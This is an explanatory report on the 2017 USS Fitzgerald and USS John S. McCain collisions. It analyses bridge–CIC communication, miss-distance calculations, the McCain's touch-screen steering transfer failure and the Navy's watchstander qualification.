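The executive officer told investigators that he did not trust the OOD, whom he rated "below average" and overconfident. He was still comfortable with the team because the surface warfare coordinator, who had joined the Navy in 1994, could back up the bridge from the CIC. But the coordinator said, "My involvement with the bridge is somewhat limited."

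The executive officer had identified the weak point in the watch and was relying on the coordinator in the combat information center as a safeguard, but the coordinator did not think this was his job. He told the bridge nothing about the ACX Crystal. The executive officer never raised his doubts with the commanding officer. He said that he had trusted the commanding officer's judgment of her more than his own, and that he was tired and was thinking about the engineering drills due to start at 06:00. He gave this account after the collision, when he had reasons to present himself as having seen the danger, but it hardly flatters him, which makes it easier to believe.

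### The last 22 minutes

The NTSB took most of the distances in this timeline from the container ship's data recorder. The table marks events that only the US Navy reported.

| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 01:08 | 12 miles | OOD sees two ships on the SPS-73 and has trouble acquiring them |
| 01:12 | 10 miles | OOD sees the ACX Crystal's lights off the starboard bow |
| 01:15–01:19 | 6.5 miles at the end | ACX Crystal turns left, from 089° to 069°, as its voyage plan required |
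| 01:17 (Navy) | | OOD gets a CPA of 1,500 yards for a ship she takes to be the ACX Crystal |
| 01:20–01:22 | | Junior officer of the deck reports the ships to starboard and advises slowing down |
| 01:22–01:24 | | Fitzgerald turns right, from 190° to 200° |
| 01:25 (Navy) | 3 miles | OOD sees the ACX Crystal closing fast and considers turning to 240° |
| 01:27 (Navy) | | OOD orders the turn to 240° and cancels it |
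| 01:27:35 | | ACX Crystal's second officer flashes a signal lamp; nobody on the destroyer recalled seeing it |
| 01:29:25 | | ACX Crystal begins turning right |
| 01:30:06 | | Fitzgerald's throttles first advance |
| 01:30:32 | 0 | Collision |

The junior officer of the deck had spent most of the transit keeping a lookout and teaching a new conning officer to do the same. The US Navy found that the watch kept lookouts only on the port side, although all the crossing ships were to starboard. When the junior officer of the deck went out to the starboard bridge wing and looked through the big binoculars, she quickly understood the situation. She urged the officer of the deck to come and see, and told her to slow down. The officer of the deck answered that slowing would make things worse.

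The junior officer of the deck came closest of anyone on watch that night to doing what the system of checks required. She noticed a danger, said so and proposed a response. She had been commissioned two years before the OOD but had not stood a navigational watch in those waters. After the OOD rejected her advice, nobody took the disagreement any further. Defense News' *The Drift* (2020) argued that the OOD should have called the commanding officer at that point, because saying that a maneuver would make the situation worse implied that the situation was already not good.

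### Working out the miss distance

The officer of the deck relied on the automatic radar plotting aid, which she told investigators showed the nearer ship passing behind the destroyer with a closest point of approach of 0.75 mile. She said she was comfortable with this, although it was a quarter of the distance at which she had to call the commanding officer. The figure was correct for a few minutes at best.

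A CPA depends on how one ship moves relative to the other, so the way to find it is to split each ship's velocity into a north–south part and an east–west part and subtract. At 01:14 another container ship's ARPA had the Fitzgerald making 19.8 knots. (The 22.1 knots that the NTSB gives for the moment of impact includes a burst of acceleration in the last half-minute.) A ship on course 190° is heading 10° west of due south, so the destroyer was moving

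19.8 × cos 10° = 19.5 knots south and 19.8 × sin 10° = 3.4 knots west.

The ACX Crystal, on 069° at 18.4 knots, was moving

18.4 × cos 69° = 6.6 knots north and 18.4 × sin 69° = 17.2 knots east.

Relative to the destroyer, the container ship was moving north at 19.5 + 6.6 = 26.1 knots and east at 3.4 + 17.2 = 20.6 knots. Its relative speed was therefore 33.3 knots, which is consistent with the NTSB's statement that the ships were closing at more than 30 knots.

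The same sum for course 200° puts the destroyer at 18.6 knots south and 6.8 knots west. The turn had therefore taken 0.9 knot off its southward speed and added 3.3 knots toward the west, where the ACX Crystal was coming from. The combined change is about 3.5 knots:

2 × 19.8 × sin 5° = 3.45 knots.

A difference of 3.45 knots over eight minutes comes to 0.46 mile. Without the turn, the destroyer would have been 0.46 mile farther on, roughly to the east-southeast, at the time of the collision. The ships would have been closest about 20 seconds later, at 0.42 mile, which is near the half mile that the NTSB calculated from the recorded tracks. This method is accurate only to about a tenth of a mile because it treats each ship as a point and the turn as instantaneous.

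The ACX Crystal had also turned. Projecting both ships backward from the collision at these courses and speeds, and assuming the container ship turned at 01:17, puts them 6.6 miles apart at 01:19, 10.1 miles at 01:12 and 12.1 miles at 01:08. These distances are close to the NTSB's 6.5, 10 and 12 miles, so the same simple model can estimate the correct CPA at each stage.

| Period | Fitzgerald | ACX Crystal | Result if both ships held on |
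|---|---|---|---|
| Before 01:15 | 190° | 089° | ACX Crystal crosses ahead, CPA about 0.85 mile |
| 01:19 to 01:22 | 190° | 069° | ACX Crystal passes astern, CPA about 0.4 mile |
| After 01:24 | 200° | 069° | Collision |

If the OOD had managed to acquire the ACX Crystal at 01:08, ARPA would have shown it crossing ahead of the Fitzgerald. At 01:19 the correct prediction was that it would cross behind, and at 01:24 that the ships would collide. A turn by either ship invalidates any earlier CPA. ARPA also calculates from past echoes, so for a minute or so after a turn its figures still partly reflect the old courses.

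The accounts disagree about when the OOD got her figure. The US Navy puts it at 01:17, but the OOD said the ship was about 4 miles away, a distance that the ACX Crystal did not reach until between 01:23 and 01:24. If the Navy's time is right, she took the reading while the container ship was turning. If she remembered the distance correctly, she took it while her own ship was turning. (If she was tracking another ship, as the Navy thought possible, it told her nothing about the ACX Crystal at all.)

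Either way, she needed a new calculation once the destroyer was steady on 200°. The ships were then nearly 4 miles apart, a little over six minutes before the collision. Anyone in either room could have started a maneuvering-board plot at 01:24 and had an answer by 01:28. ARPA would have been quicker. The US Navy's timeline suggests that somebody may have been close to the answer. At 01:25 the watch knew of two ships besides the ACX Crystal and had calculated that one of them posed a risk of collision. The Navy does not say who made that calculation or whether anyone passed it on, but it reports that the watch made no further calculations of course and speed.

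### Small turns and large ones

The model also helps to judge the advice that the OOD turned down. If the destroyer had stayed on 190° and slowed at 01:22 from 19.8 knots to about 15, it would have lost its 0.4-mile lead and met the ACX Crystal almost exactly. So she was right that slowing down could make the situation worse. But this was true only of a modest reduction. At 10 knots the container ship would have crossed about half a mile ahead of the destroyer, and at 5 knots about 1.2 miles ahead. A turn to 240° would have given a CPA of more than 1.5 miles. (Real ships take time to slow and turn, so the true margins would have been somewhat smaller.)

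The rules of the road require the give-way vessel to take substantial action because a small change can turn a near miss into a collision. The Fitzgerald was on course to pass narrowly ahead of the other ship. A 10° change of course would have led to a collision, so the Fitzgerald needed a larger change of course or speed to pass safely behind.

The OOD told investigators that she had considered turning right to pass behind both ships but decided against it because she would be heading toward land. The Izu Peninsula was 8.2 miles away, and ten minutes at 20 knots directly toward it would have covered 3.3 miles. The NTSB found no ships to starboard that would have been in the way.

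Why did the destroyer turn right by 10°? Her deck log and the Wan Hai 266's ARPA independently recorded the turn, which made the difference between a near miss and a collision. The US Navy's public report omits it and, according to Defense News, Rear Admiral Fort's report does too.

Defense News suggested that the turn was an attempt to avoid the ACX Crystal, in the right direction but much too small. The timing fits, since the turn came just as the two officers were discussing the ships. But the OOD told investigators that she had believed the destroyer would clear both ships and had rejected a turn to starboard. The Japanese investigators' explanation, that she was returning to her planned track, fits her account better and is more likely, though not certain. An officer who thinks she will pass three-quarters of a mile ahead of a ship has no obvious reason to put off a small correction.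 If that was what she was doing, she needed to check how the new course changed the CPA, and there is no sign that anybody did.

### The last orders

According to the US Navy's timeline, the officer of the deck ordered a turn to 240° at 01:27, when the ships were about 2 miles apart, and canceled the order within a minute. She then ordered more speed and a hard turn to the left. Nobody carried out these orders until the boatswain's mate of the watch took over the helm at 01:29.

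In the NTSB's account, events happen later and closer together. The OOD said she realized about a minute before the collision that the ship would not clear. She ordered the conning officer to come hard right, cancelled the order before he could relay it, and ordered hard left and flank speed, the highest setting. The boatswain's mate said he "just grabbed the wheel" from the helmsman. According to the US Navy's *Comprehensive Review of Recent Surface Force Incidents* (2017), the conning officer "froze", and he and the OOD both ended up shouting orders at the helm.

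The engine records support the later timing. The throttles first moved at 01:30:06, 26 seconds before the impact, and then twice more at eight-second intervals. The Navy's time of 01:29 for the boatswain's mate's intervention may be right for the rudder, but it is about a minute too early for the engines. The timing matters for judging the OOD because if she cancelled a turn to 240° with more than three minutes left, she gave up a maneuver that would probably have worked, whereas with one minute left she had only two bad options. The published evidence does not establish when she cancelled it.

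In either version, relaying orders through the conning officer added a delay when there was no time to spare. He was also inexperienced, having joined the Navy that January, and was standing his first bridge watch in those waters. Nobody in the chain sounded the collision alarm, so the sailors asleep below had no warning.

### What the McCain's CIC did

The McCain's failure was different. The performance of its CIC is also much harder to assess, because neither the US Navy's collision report nor its wider review describes the watch there position by position. The Navy's published account does show that the crew detected the tanker in good time.

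At about 04:36, as the McCain neared the Singapore Strait, the people tracking ships on radar switched the SPS-67 from automatic to manual tracking, as the Fitzgerald's crew had done. The Navy gives no reason. Automatic trackers can jump from one echo to another when ships pass close together, so the choice may have been sensible in that traffic. The radar first picked up the Alnic MC at about 04:54, half an hour before the collision. It was slightly to port of the bow and within 8 miles, among a group of ships going the same way. The watch did not discuss how to maneuver around them.

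The destroyer sped up to 20 knots to make up lost time and overtook several ships, one at 600 yards. At about 05:20, supervisors reported that the AIS picture was so cluttered it was "useless". The log had also recorded one surface search radar as out of order just after midnight, although the same Navy report states that all navigation equipment was working properly.

Then the bridge team thought it had lost steering. At 05:21 the Alnic MC was 582 yards off the McCain's port bow, on almost the same course, making 9.6 knots to the destroyer's 18.6. If both ships had held course, the McCain would have passed the tanker at about 520 yards, which is close, but it had passed other ships about as closely that morning. By 05:23 the destroyer had swung 34° to the left and the tanker was 368 yards away. As on the Fitzgerald, a turn had made every earlier calculation useless, but the McCain's crew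 had not ordered the turn and had about three minutes to notice what the ship was doing.

The John S. McCain's bridge team did not realize that the ship was crossing the bow of the tanker Alnic MC, according to the Naval Safety Command's *USS John S McCain Collision*, a Navy training summary. The combat information center could have helped, because its people were not dealing with the steering problem and could have told the bridge that the range to the tanker was falling, which the bridge did not know. No published account mentions such a call.

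The tanker's crew could do little to prevent the collision. An investigation report quoted in the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* found that the Alnic MC's master would have had to act at least 80 seconds beforehand. With 55 seconds left, it still looked as though the destroyer would overtake the tanker. The tanker's recorder captured the master saying, "This guy thinks he can cut through."

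The US Navy's review separates causes, where a correction would have prevented a collision, from contributing factors, where it might have. It lists the failures of the McCain's combat information center, along with some of the bridge's, as contributing factors. That seems right, because better reports from the center would have helped only if they had reached the bridge and changed what people did there within three minutes of confusion about the controls.

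The McCain collision also complicates the NTSB's remedy for the Fitzgerald, which was a more senior officer on the bridge. The McCain's commanding officer had been on the bridge since 01:15 and his executive officer since 04:30, and the ship had posted two extra people to help with navigation and traffic. But the OOD and the conning officer on watch at the time of the collision had not attended the briefing for the passage the afternoon before. Senior people on the bridge can back up a watch team, as when the executive officer pointed out, 73 seconds before the impact, that the ship was not slowing as it should, but they can also end up looking at the same problem as everyone else.

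### Teaching the two rooms to work together

The US Navy's review of four 2017 accidents concluded that in each, the bridge and CIC teams had not worked together to solve problems. The closest parallel to the Fitzgerald is the cruiser USS Lake Champlain, which collided with a South Korean fishing boat in May. Its watch had tracked the boat on a steady course and speed, on and off for more than an hour. The bridge and the CIC did not agree on whether the cruiser's planned maneuvers were safe, and the cruiser then turned across the boat's bow.

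That is good evidence against blaming the collisions on two unlucky groups of people. It is weaker evidence of how common the problem was, because the review started with ships that had accidents. The bridge and the CIC may have communicated just as little on destroyers that never had one.

In 2020 the NTSB recommended that the US Navy revise its courses in bridge resource management to improve communication within and between bridge and CIC teams. This training, which merchant shipping requires of its deck officers, teaches a watch to use all the people, equipment and information available, and teaches junior officers to challenge senior ones when they see danger. In support, the board cited a published estimate that 60 percent of marine accidents blamed on human operators involve ineffective communication. That category is so broad that it offers little insight into this accident, and the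 NTSB's interviews are better support for the recommendation.

The training is not a complete remedy. The second officer of the ACX Crystal held the merchant qualifications for his post, in a system that requires this training, yet he watched the destroyer approach without acquiring it on ARPA or sounding the ship's whistle. A course also would not have fixed the SPS-67. But the training does address what went wrong between the OOD and her assistant, and the habit each room had of leaving the other to its work. That habit persisted on the Fitzgerald after the ship nearly collided with another vessel in mid-May. According to the US Navy, the ship's leaders made no effort to find out why the near collision happened.

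The review of October 2017 had already proposed that the Navy add a CIC to its bridge simulators ashore and evaluate the two teams together in the simulators and at sea. By August 2020, the NTSB reported, the Navy had introduced workshops in bridge resource management, standardized its standing orders, and begun checking the competence of its officers. The board issued its recommendation anyway, so it evidently thought the training still needed work. Its list of the Navy's actions does not show whether bridges and CICs had started talking to each other more.

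The Navy had also dismissed the commanding officers of both destroyers and the commander of the Seventh Fleet, in whose area the collisions happened, by the time it published its reports, according to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Releases Report on Preventable USS Fitzgerald*. The process was less decisive at lower ranks, where the case against the Fitzgerald's tactical action officer ended after a board of inquiry voted in her favor. The Navy wrote in its reports that a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship is absolute, but also that no single person was fully responsible for what had happened.

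## The transfer of steering control on the John S. McCain

The McCain turned across the Alnic MC's bow because the people on its bridge lost track of which console controlled the steering. The rudders and engines worked throughout. The crew misunderstood a control system that had been on the ship for about a year, and the captain had put it into a mode in which one person could transfer steering to another console by mistake.

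### Steering from a screen

The Integrated Bridge and Navigation System (IBNS) put the rudder and engine controls on touch screens and linked them to the radars and electronic charts. The Navy bought it partly to reduce the number of sailors needed on the bridge. Miller, Rose and colleagues reported in ProPublica that a dozen or more sailors could crowd a destroyer's bridge, and that the IBNS would let as few as three navigate the ship. The Navy announced its first contract with the defense company Northrop Grumman in 2008, and the first destroyer sailed with the system three years later. In 2016 the McCain became the first ship in the Seventh Fleet to receive it.

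According to Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, sailors could steer the McCain from five stations. Four were on the bridge: the helm, the lee helm beside it, a forward helm station and a command station. The fifth, aft steering, was near the stern, and crews normally kept it for emergencies. In routine steaming the helmsman controlled both the steering and the engine thrust. When the ship entered port, or whenever the captain ordered it, the lee helmsman took over the thrust. The lee helmsman could also steer the ship from that station, but crews rarely used it that way.

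The destroyer has two propeller shafts, each with its own throttle. A watchstander could "gang" the throttles on the screen, so that moving one moved both. With the throttles unganged, each shaft ran at its own speed.

How control passed between stations depended on the steering mode. In computer-assisted manual mode, a sailor could steer with a wheel or from a screen, and a computer passed the order to the rudders. To transfer control, a sailor at each of the two stations had to press a button. In backup manual mode, orders came only from the wheels at the helm and aft steering, and they went through analog circuits instead of the steering computer. In this mode, the software also offered control to the other stations automatically, and a sailor at any of them could accept it without the agreement of the sailor who was steering, who might not notice.

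The designers had a sound reason to let one station take steering control from another without its agreement. If an attack wrecked the bridge, sailors elsewhere would need to steer without waiting for an answer from people who might be dead. In a crowded strait, the same feature meant a single wrong touch could take steering away from the helmsman.

The helm and aft steering each had a large red button called the "emergency override to manual". Pressing it took control from every other station and gave it to the station where it was pressed.

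### Why the captain chose backup manual

The IBNS had problems before it reached the McCain. Miller and colleagues reported that the Navy found in 2014 that one component malfunctioned when tracking more than 150 ships. The Navy told sailors to delete tracks before they reached that number. Too much AIS data could also overload the system, and the remedy was to disconnect the feed. A former Navy technician told Miller and colleagues that his coworkers had sometimes disabled the touch screens because accidental taps moved the rudder.

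The McCain's IBNS began to crash when it tried to combine radar images with data from the navigation computer. Technicians who came aboard in January 2017 could not reproduce the fault, but told the captain that the potential for such failures was "inherent". By March his engineers were calling the system "unstable". It issued alerts on 63 occasions in August before the collision, an average of three a day. Most concerned the steering, and the crew cleared most of them quickly. The Navy had waived the requirement for a specially trained technician on board because it was short of staff, and the executive officer told investigators that the usual fix was to reboot. Technicians were waiting in Singapore to check the system fully.

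At about 04:35 on 21 August the system raised another false alarm, and the captain ordered the helmsman to shift to backup manual. He told investigators that he and two other destroyer captains in Japan had discussed the IBNS and thought its automated functions were too complex for crowded water. "I'm a dinosaur, maybe, but that's why I do it," he said. He also believed that backup manual gave a more direct link between the wheel and the steering gear, according to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a digest of the Navy and NTSB reports. The Navy's written guidance named computer-assisted manual as the normal mode, but crews on the McCain and similar ships commonly used backup manual.

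The captain was right that backup manual mode put less machinery between the wheel and the rudder. It also removed the two-person transfer, and nobody seems to have made that clear to him. Navy investigators concluded that the system had "known vulnerabilities" that the Navy had not clearly communicated to the ships using it. The McCain's copy of the system's manual was three years out of date.

It is harder to say whether he was right to distrust the system. After testing, the NTSB ruled out the electrical, mechanical and hydraulic parts of the steering as causes, and most of the alarms were false. But false steering alarms three times a day are themselves a fault, because they lead a crew to expect the steering to fail. That expectation made the helmsman's report of a steering failure easy to believe.

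### From the order to the collision

The helmsman, who had steered the ship on his own only six times before, had taken the wheel a few minutes earlier so that another sailor could eat. A current of about 1.5 knots was coming from slightly right of the bow, and he was holding one to four degrees of right rudder to keep the bow from turning left while also working the throttles to keep the speed at 20 knots. The captain saw him struggling with both tasks and ordered the watch to transfer thrust control to the lee helmsman.

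| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 04:36 | Helmsman shifts to backup manual on the captain's order |
| 05:19 | Captain orders thrust moved to the lee helm |
| 05:20:39 | Steering moves to the lee helm |
| About 05:21 | Helmsman reports loss of steering |
| 05:22:05 | Captain orders 10 knots; only the port shaft slows |
| 05:22:45 | Captain orders 5 knots |
| 05:23:01 | Aft steering takes control |
| About 05:23:15 | The helm takes control back |
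| 05:23:27 | Aft steering takes control again |
| 05:23:58 | Collision |

The captain's order was reasonable. After the collision, the Navy told every destroyer captain with an IBNS to split the two jobs in the same way. But the McCain's captain had not mentioned the change when he briefed the crew on the passage, and the helmsman could remember doing it only once or twice. The NTSB found that changing the setup of critical controls close to other ships increased the risk of an accident (reprinted in PassageMaker). The crew could have made the change safely an hour earlier, in open water.

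Transferring thrust control took two steps because each shaft had its own control. The boatswain's mate of the watch leaned over the helmsman's screen and used a drop-down menu to pass the port shaft to the lee helm. Before he could pass the starboard shaft, steering control moved to the lee helm too. The helmsman turned his wheel slightly left and then slightly right, but the ship did not respond. He called out that he had lost steering, as the Navy had trained him to do. Miller and colleagues time his call at 05:20:39, but the system's data show steering moving to the lee helm at that moment, so he must have called out some seconds later.

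The boatswain's mate then had to announce the emergency over the loudspeakers and left the thrust transfer half done. The lee helmsman told investigators that he had leaned across and finished it, but the helmsman remembered doing it with the boatswain's mate's advice.

Professional Mariner, quoting the NTSB, reported that the steering mode changed from backup manual to computer-assisted manual when steering control moved to the lee helm. This fits the Singapore description, in which a sailor could steer from a screen only in a computer-assisted mode. The lee helmsman did not know that he was steering and gave no rudder order, so the rudders went to the center. The helmsman had been holding right rudder, and without it the ship began to drift left. By 05:22, before anybody had touched the throttles, it had swung about 12 degrees.

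The throttles made this much worse. Transferring the thrust had unganged them, and the lee helmsman did not notice. When he received the order for 10 knots, he pulled back the port shaft's slider and expected both shafts to slow. He remembered ticking the box that ganged the throttles again, but the Navy and the NTSB found that they stayed separate. The port shaft's order fell to 44 revolutions a minute while the starboard shaft's stayed at 87, and the greater thrust on the right side turned the ship left. According to the U.S. Navy, the starboard shaft kept pushing at the old speed for 68 seconds. This also kept the ship from slowing as it should, which the executive officer noticed.

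Nobody on the bridge could explain the turn. The captain remembered staring at an indicator that correctly showed the rudders at zero while the ship swung left. He and the executive officer were thinking about the steering, but the engines were by then causing the faster turn. The bridge had numerous displays of shaft speed, and NTSB investigators who visited a similar destroyer could read its displays from almost anywhere on the bridge.

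The headings and speeds recorded by the Singapore investigators show how the turn took the destroyer into the tanker's path. The tanker was on course 230° at about 9.6 knots. The last two columns split the destroyer's velocity into one part toward the tanker's course line and one along the strait, as in the Fitzgerald calculation.

| Time | Course | Speed (knots) | Toward the tanker's line | Along the strait |
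|---|---|---|---|---|
| 05:21 | 228° | 18.6 | 0.6 | 18.6 |
| 05:22 | 216° | 18.4 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| 05:23 | 194° | 15.8 | 9.3 | 12.8 |
| 05:23:25 | 183° | 13.8 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| 05:23:40 | 177° | 11.8 | 9.4 | 7.1 |

At 05:21 the destroyer was about 530 yards to the side of the tanker's track, and at 05:23 about 270 yards. It covered the remaining distance in less than a minute. Until about 05:23:25 it was moving along the strait faster than the tanker, so the tanker's master had some reason to think it would pass ahead. After that the tanker was gaining on it. Slowing down was a natural order for a captain who thought he could not steer, but the McCain was already turning left, and slowing took away speed that might have carried it clear.

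The Transport Safety Investigation Bureau also recorded that at about 05:23 a lookout on the bridge reported to the combat information center that the ship was being drawn toward the tanker, and the center relayed the report back to the bridge. The warning was accurate but came less than a minute before the collision.

### The red button

The crew had a written procedure for a loss of steering. The first step was for the helmsman to press the emergency override button on his console. This would have returned control of the rudder to him, because the button gives control to the station where it is pressed. The NTSB concluded that the collision probably would not have happened if he had pressed it.

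The helmsman thought the button would transfer control to aft steering, so he did not press it. The officer of the deck told him to go on to the next step, in which aft steering takes over. She told investigators that she had skipped the first step because she believed the ship was already in backup manual. It had been in that mode until 05:20:39, when steering control moved and the mode changed without anyone on the bridge noticing.

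Many of the crew shared the helmsman's mistake about the button, and it caused more trouble two minutes later. At 05:23:01 a sailor in aft steering pressed the button there and took control. For the first time since steering control had moved, the person steering the ship knew he had control of the rudder. A sailor on the bridge then pressed the helm's button, intending to help send control aft, but this took control away from aft steering. The two stations talked by headset, and aft steering took control again at 05:23:27.

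Accounts differ on how long the steering transfers took. Miller and colleagues wrote that steering changed hands three times in 16 seconds, but the times they give for the first and last changes are 26 seconds apart. Professional Mariner also gave 26 seconds, a figure it took from the NTSB's report. According to the Singapore report, aft steering took over twice within 17 seconds.

At the second takeover, the rudders swung left, toward the tanker. According to the Naval Safety Command, the rudder order at aft steering was already set to 33 degrees left without the sailor there knowing it, and the rudders followed that order as soon as he had control. The Singapore investigators thought he had deliberately turned the rudders left to test his control and had not recentered them before changing modes. The NTSB called the order inadvertent. Whether it was deliberate matters for judging the sailor,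 but less for explaining the collision, because the ship had already turned about 45 degrees by 05:23:25 and turned only about six more in the next quarter of a minute. The mistake mainly left the crew less time to turn right. They did apply right rudder, and the ship was holding a nearly steady heading when the tanker struck it.

The same emergency procedure and the captain's standing orders both required the bridge to tell nearby ships by radio about the steering problem. The crew switched on the two red lights that mark a ship unable to maneuver, but did not make the radio call. The tanker's master had called the destroyer at about 05:21 and got no answer. The NTSB thought a radio warning would have given him information he needed to act.

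### Who moved the steering

No investigation has established who transferred the steering to the lee helm. The helmsman, the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate all denied touching any control that could have transferred it. The NTSB thought somebody had probably taken control of it at the lee helm station, which was possible only because the system was in backup manual. The Navy's confidential report, which ProPublica obtained, concluded that a "watchstander had to have performed this action".

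Both conclusions were reached by elimination. The system's digital logs showed no malfunction that would have transferred steering control, so a person must have transferred it. That is probably right, since the lee helmsman was taking over thrust on a screen that also let him take the steering, and he could have touched the wrong part of it without knowing. But the system under suspicion kept those logs, and in January the Navy's technicians had failed to reproduce faults that the crew had seen. A software error that left no trace is unlikely, but the published evidence does not quite rule it out.

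Two people could have discovered the mistake by reading their screens, because both consoles displayed the name of the station that was steering. ProPublica described the indicator as a small box with green text, only a little larger than the 12-point type of an ordinary letter. The lee helmsman's console displayed his station's name for more than two minutes. He was on loan from a cruiser without an IBNS and was badly short of sleep.

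### How the investigators explained it

The NTSB gave the Navy's poor oversight as the probable cause and listed the use of backup manual mode as a contributing factor. It also found that the design of the touch-screen steering and thrust controls "increased the likelihood of the operator errors that led to the collision."

The reasoning behind this finding is mostly about feedback. Riviera's *Touchscreens pinpointed as the cause of the collision* quotes the NTSB's argument that operators who cannot feel a control move or see its position may miss information they need. Mechanical throttles, common in aircraft and on most Navy ships, provide "both immediate and tactile feedback". Two levers side by side would have shown the lee helmsman that one shaft was at 10 knots and the other at 20, and anybody behind him could have seen it too. On the McCain he had to read two sliders and a box marked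 "ganged", which the technical manual did not explain.

Riviera's headline goes further than the NTSB did, because making an error more likely is not the same as causing it. The board also found the written procedures and the training inadequate. Soule lists the gaps the board found in the documents. The Navy's operating instructions had no steps for moving thrust between bridge stations or for ganging and unganging the throttles, and did not warn that some actions unganged them automatically. The ship's own procedures did not explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another. A helmsman could have read everything on the bridge without learning how to do what the captain ordered at 05:19, and the training had not made sure that he could do it.

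The US Navy focused on the people. It named complacency and overconfidence as primary causes, and it faulted the captain for ignoring advice from his executive officer, navigator and senior watch officer to station the sea and anchor detail earlier. He had scheduled this detail, a larger team with specially qualified sailors that takes a ship through narrow waters, for 06:00 to give the crew more rest. The criticism is fair, because the detail would have put a master helmsman and a qualified lee helmsman at the two consoles. But the Navy also stated that nobody on the bridge, including the captain and the executive officer, had been properly trained to operate the console during a steering failure, which makes it hard to attribute the collision mainly to overconfidence.

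The Navy's other actions suggest that it knew the equipment was part of the problem. Its Comprehensive Review referred to the IBNS's known vulnerabilities in transferring steering and thrust. The review also criticized designers for adding automation to save money without considering operators who were used to older equipment. Miller and colleagues found that the Navy's engineers had meanwhile sent every destroyer instructions warning that the system's flexibility could lead to an "inadvertent transfer of control". In the fall of 2018, a second set required captains to certify that their crews could transfer the controls between stations.

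In January 2018, after the first of these warnings, the admiral in charge of discipline recommended the McCain's captain for court-martial. The Navy charged him with homicide but dropped the charge before trial, and he pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. A Navy spokesman later told ProPublica that there was no single cause and cited human error compounded by complacency and disregard for watchstanding requirements. Northrop Grumman also defended the system.

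Singapore's Transport Safety Investigation Bureau relied on redacted witness statements from the Coast Guard and information from the US Navy. It explained the turn as a "series of missteps" after the transfer of thrust, which it attributed to inadequate training. It described how the system unganged the throttles and how backup manual mode let any station take the steering, but it did not criticize the design. Instead, it said the sailors had failed to recognize these features.

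The two boards also differed on the tanker. Singapore's investigators thought that stopping the tanker would have given its master more time to assess the situation, and that he should have sounded a warning. The tanker stayed on autopilot as the destroyer turned, and its engine order changed only from full to half ahead, about 14 seconds before the impact. In a simulator, another mariner playing the master's part also slowed down instead of turning, but he ordered full astern. The NTSB concluded that the master could not reasonably have recognized the danger in time, and that the extra person his company required on the bridge would probably have made no difference. The speeds in the table above support the NTSB on the first point.

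### The return to physical throttles

The NTSB issued seven recommendations to the Navy. According to Maritime Professional's *NTSB Weighs in on McCain Collision*, it recommended that crews stay in computer-assisted modes except in an emergency, and that the Navy apply ASTM F1166, a standard for human-centered design, when it modernizes controls like the IBNS. It also recommended written procedures for transferring control and ganging throttles, and better training standards.

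By August 2019, two months after the NTSB adopted its report, the Navy had decided to return its destroyers to physical throttles. USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019) reports the reasons that the rear admiral in charge of the Navy's shipbuilding programs gave at an engineering conference. The Navy had surveyed crews after the Comprehensive Review, and their most common request was for throttles they could use. The admiral said that the Navy had made the destroyers' helm controls "overly complex" and described the problem as a case of "just because you can doesn't mean you should". He added that no particular specification had governed bridge design, so shipbuilders had a good deal of say in it.

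The survey recorded sailors' preferences, which are weaker evidence than a test of how many mistakes people make with each kind of control. Its results do agree with what happened on the McCain, where the lee helmsman misread a touch-screen throttle. Levers would probably have prevented the uneven slowing or at least revealed it, but they would not have kept the steering at the helm. The ship was already turning left at about 0.2 degrees a second before the throttles had any effect, and at that rate it would still have been some 35 degrees off course by 05:24. Better control over transfers has to come from the software, the choice of steering mode and training.

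The Navy planned changes beyond the levers. Its chief engineer wanted the same information in the same place on every screen, so that a sailor moving between ships of one class would not have to search for the heading. Another official said that the Navy was relocating the bridge AIS laptops. Crews had made the same complaints about these laptops as the Fitzgerald's sailors.

The throttles were to come as a kit that the Navy could install without waiting for a ship's major overhaul. USNI News reported that the first installation was due in summer 2020 on the destroyer DDG-61, which Task & Purpose identified as the USS Ramage, and that DDG-128 would be the first new ship built with them. The McCain returned to operations in June 2020, about when the Ramage was due to get its throttles.

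Navy officials told ProPublica that over seven years they would fit new destroyers with physical throttles and simplified touch screens and convert 32 existing ships. They gave the work to Northrop Grumman. If the seven years began in 2019 or 2020, the last conversions would come in 2026 or 2027. The Navy set these targets before the first installation, so they don't show how many destroyers have the new controls today. In 2019, some current and former officials were already worried that the Navy was moving too slowly.

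## How watchstanders were trained and qualified

According to the NTSB, everyone on watch on the Fitzgerald on the night of the collision was qualified by the Navy for their position. Both destroyers had a current certification in navigation. Yet some of the Fitzgerald's sailors did not know how to tune their radar or acquire a ship on it, and the three people at the McCain's consoles could not work out which of them had control of the steering. How the Navy trained and tested its sailors matters to the question of automation, because sailors could not have lost skills to automation that they had never learned.

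### How a sailor qualifies

Sailors qualify for a watch by working through a booklet of personnel qualification standards (PQS). The US Navy's Comprehensive Review describes three parts. One covers fundamentals, such as definitions and basic naval practice. Another covers the systems at the watch station, and the last lists tasks the sailor has to perform. Shipmates who already hold the qualification do most of the teaching and sign off the items. The commanding officer or someone acting for them then grants the qualification. It is valid only on that ship, so sailors who transfer to another ship have to qualify again.

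*Navy Readiness* (2019), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programs for Congress, lists what OOD candidates had to do beyond completing a booklet, as of two years after the collisions. They first had to qualify in six other jobs, including conning officer and CIC watch officer. They also had to stand at least 11 watches under instruction and take part in nine special operations, such as taking on supplies from another ship under way. At four or five hours each, the usual length on the Fitzgerald, 11 watches come to about 50 hours. The commanding officer then judged whether the candidate was ready, and the GAO found that the Navy had given commanding officers no standard criteria for deciding.

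NTSB investigators read the booklets for the Fitzgerald's main watch positions. The requirements they reported were uneven.

| Position | Understand radar, including tuning | Discuss the rules of the road and pass a written test | Demonstrate a maneuvering board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer of the deck | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Junior officer of the deck | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| CIC watch officer | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
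| CIC watch supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Surface warfare coordinator | Yes | Not listed | Yes |
| Surface warfare supervisor | Not listed | Yes | Yes |

The junior officer of the deck was supposed to advise on traffic from manual plots, but the NTSB's summary does not list her among those who had to demonstrate one. It also does not list the surface warfare coordinator, whom the executive officer was relying on to back up the bridge, among those who had to pass the test on the navigation rules. Some of these gaps may be errors in the summary, which lists requirements for the surface warfare supervisor but does not include his qualification booklet among those the investigators read.

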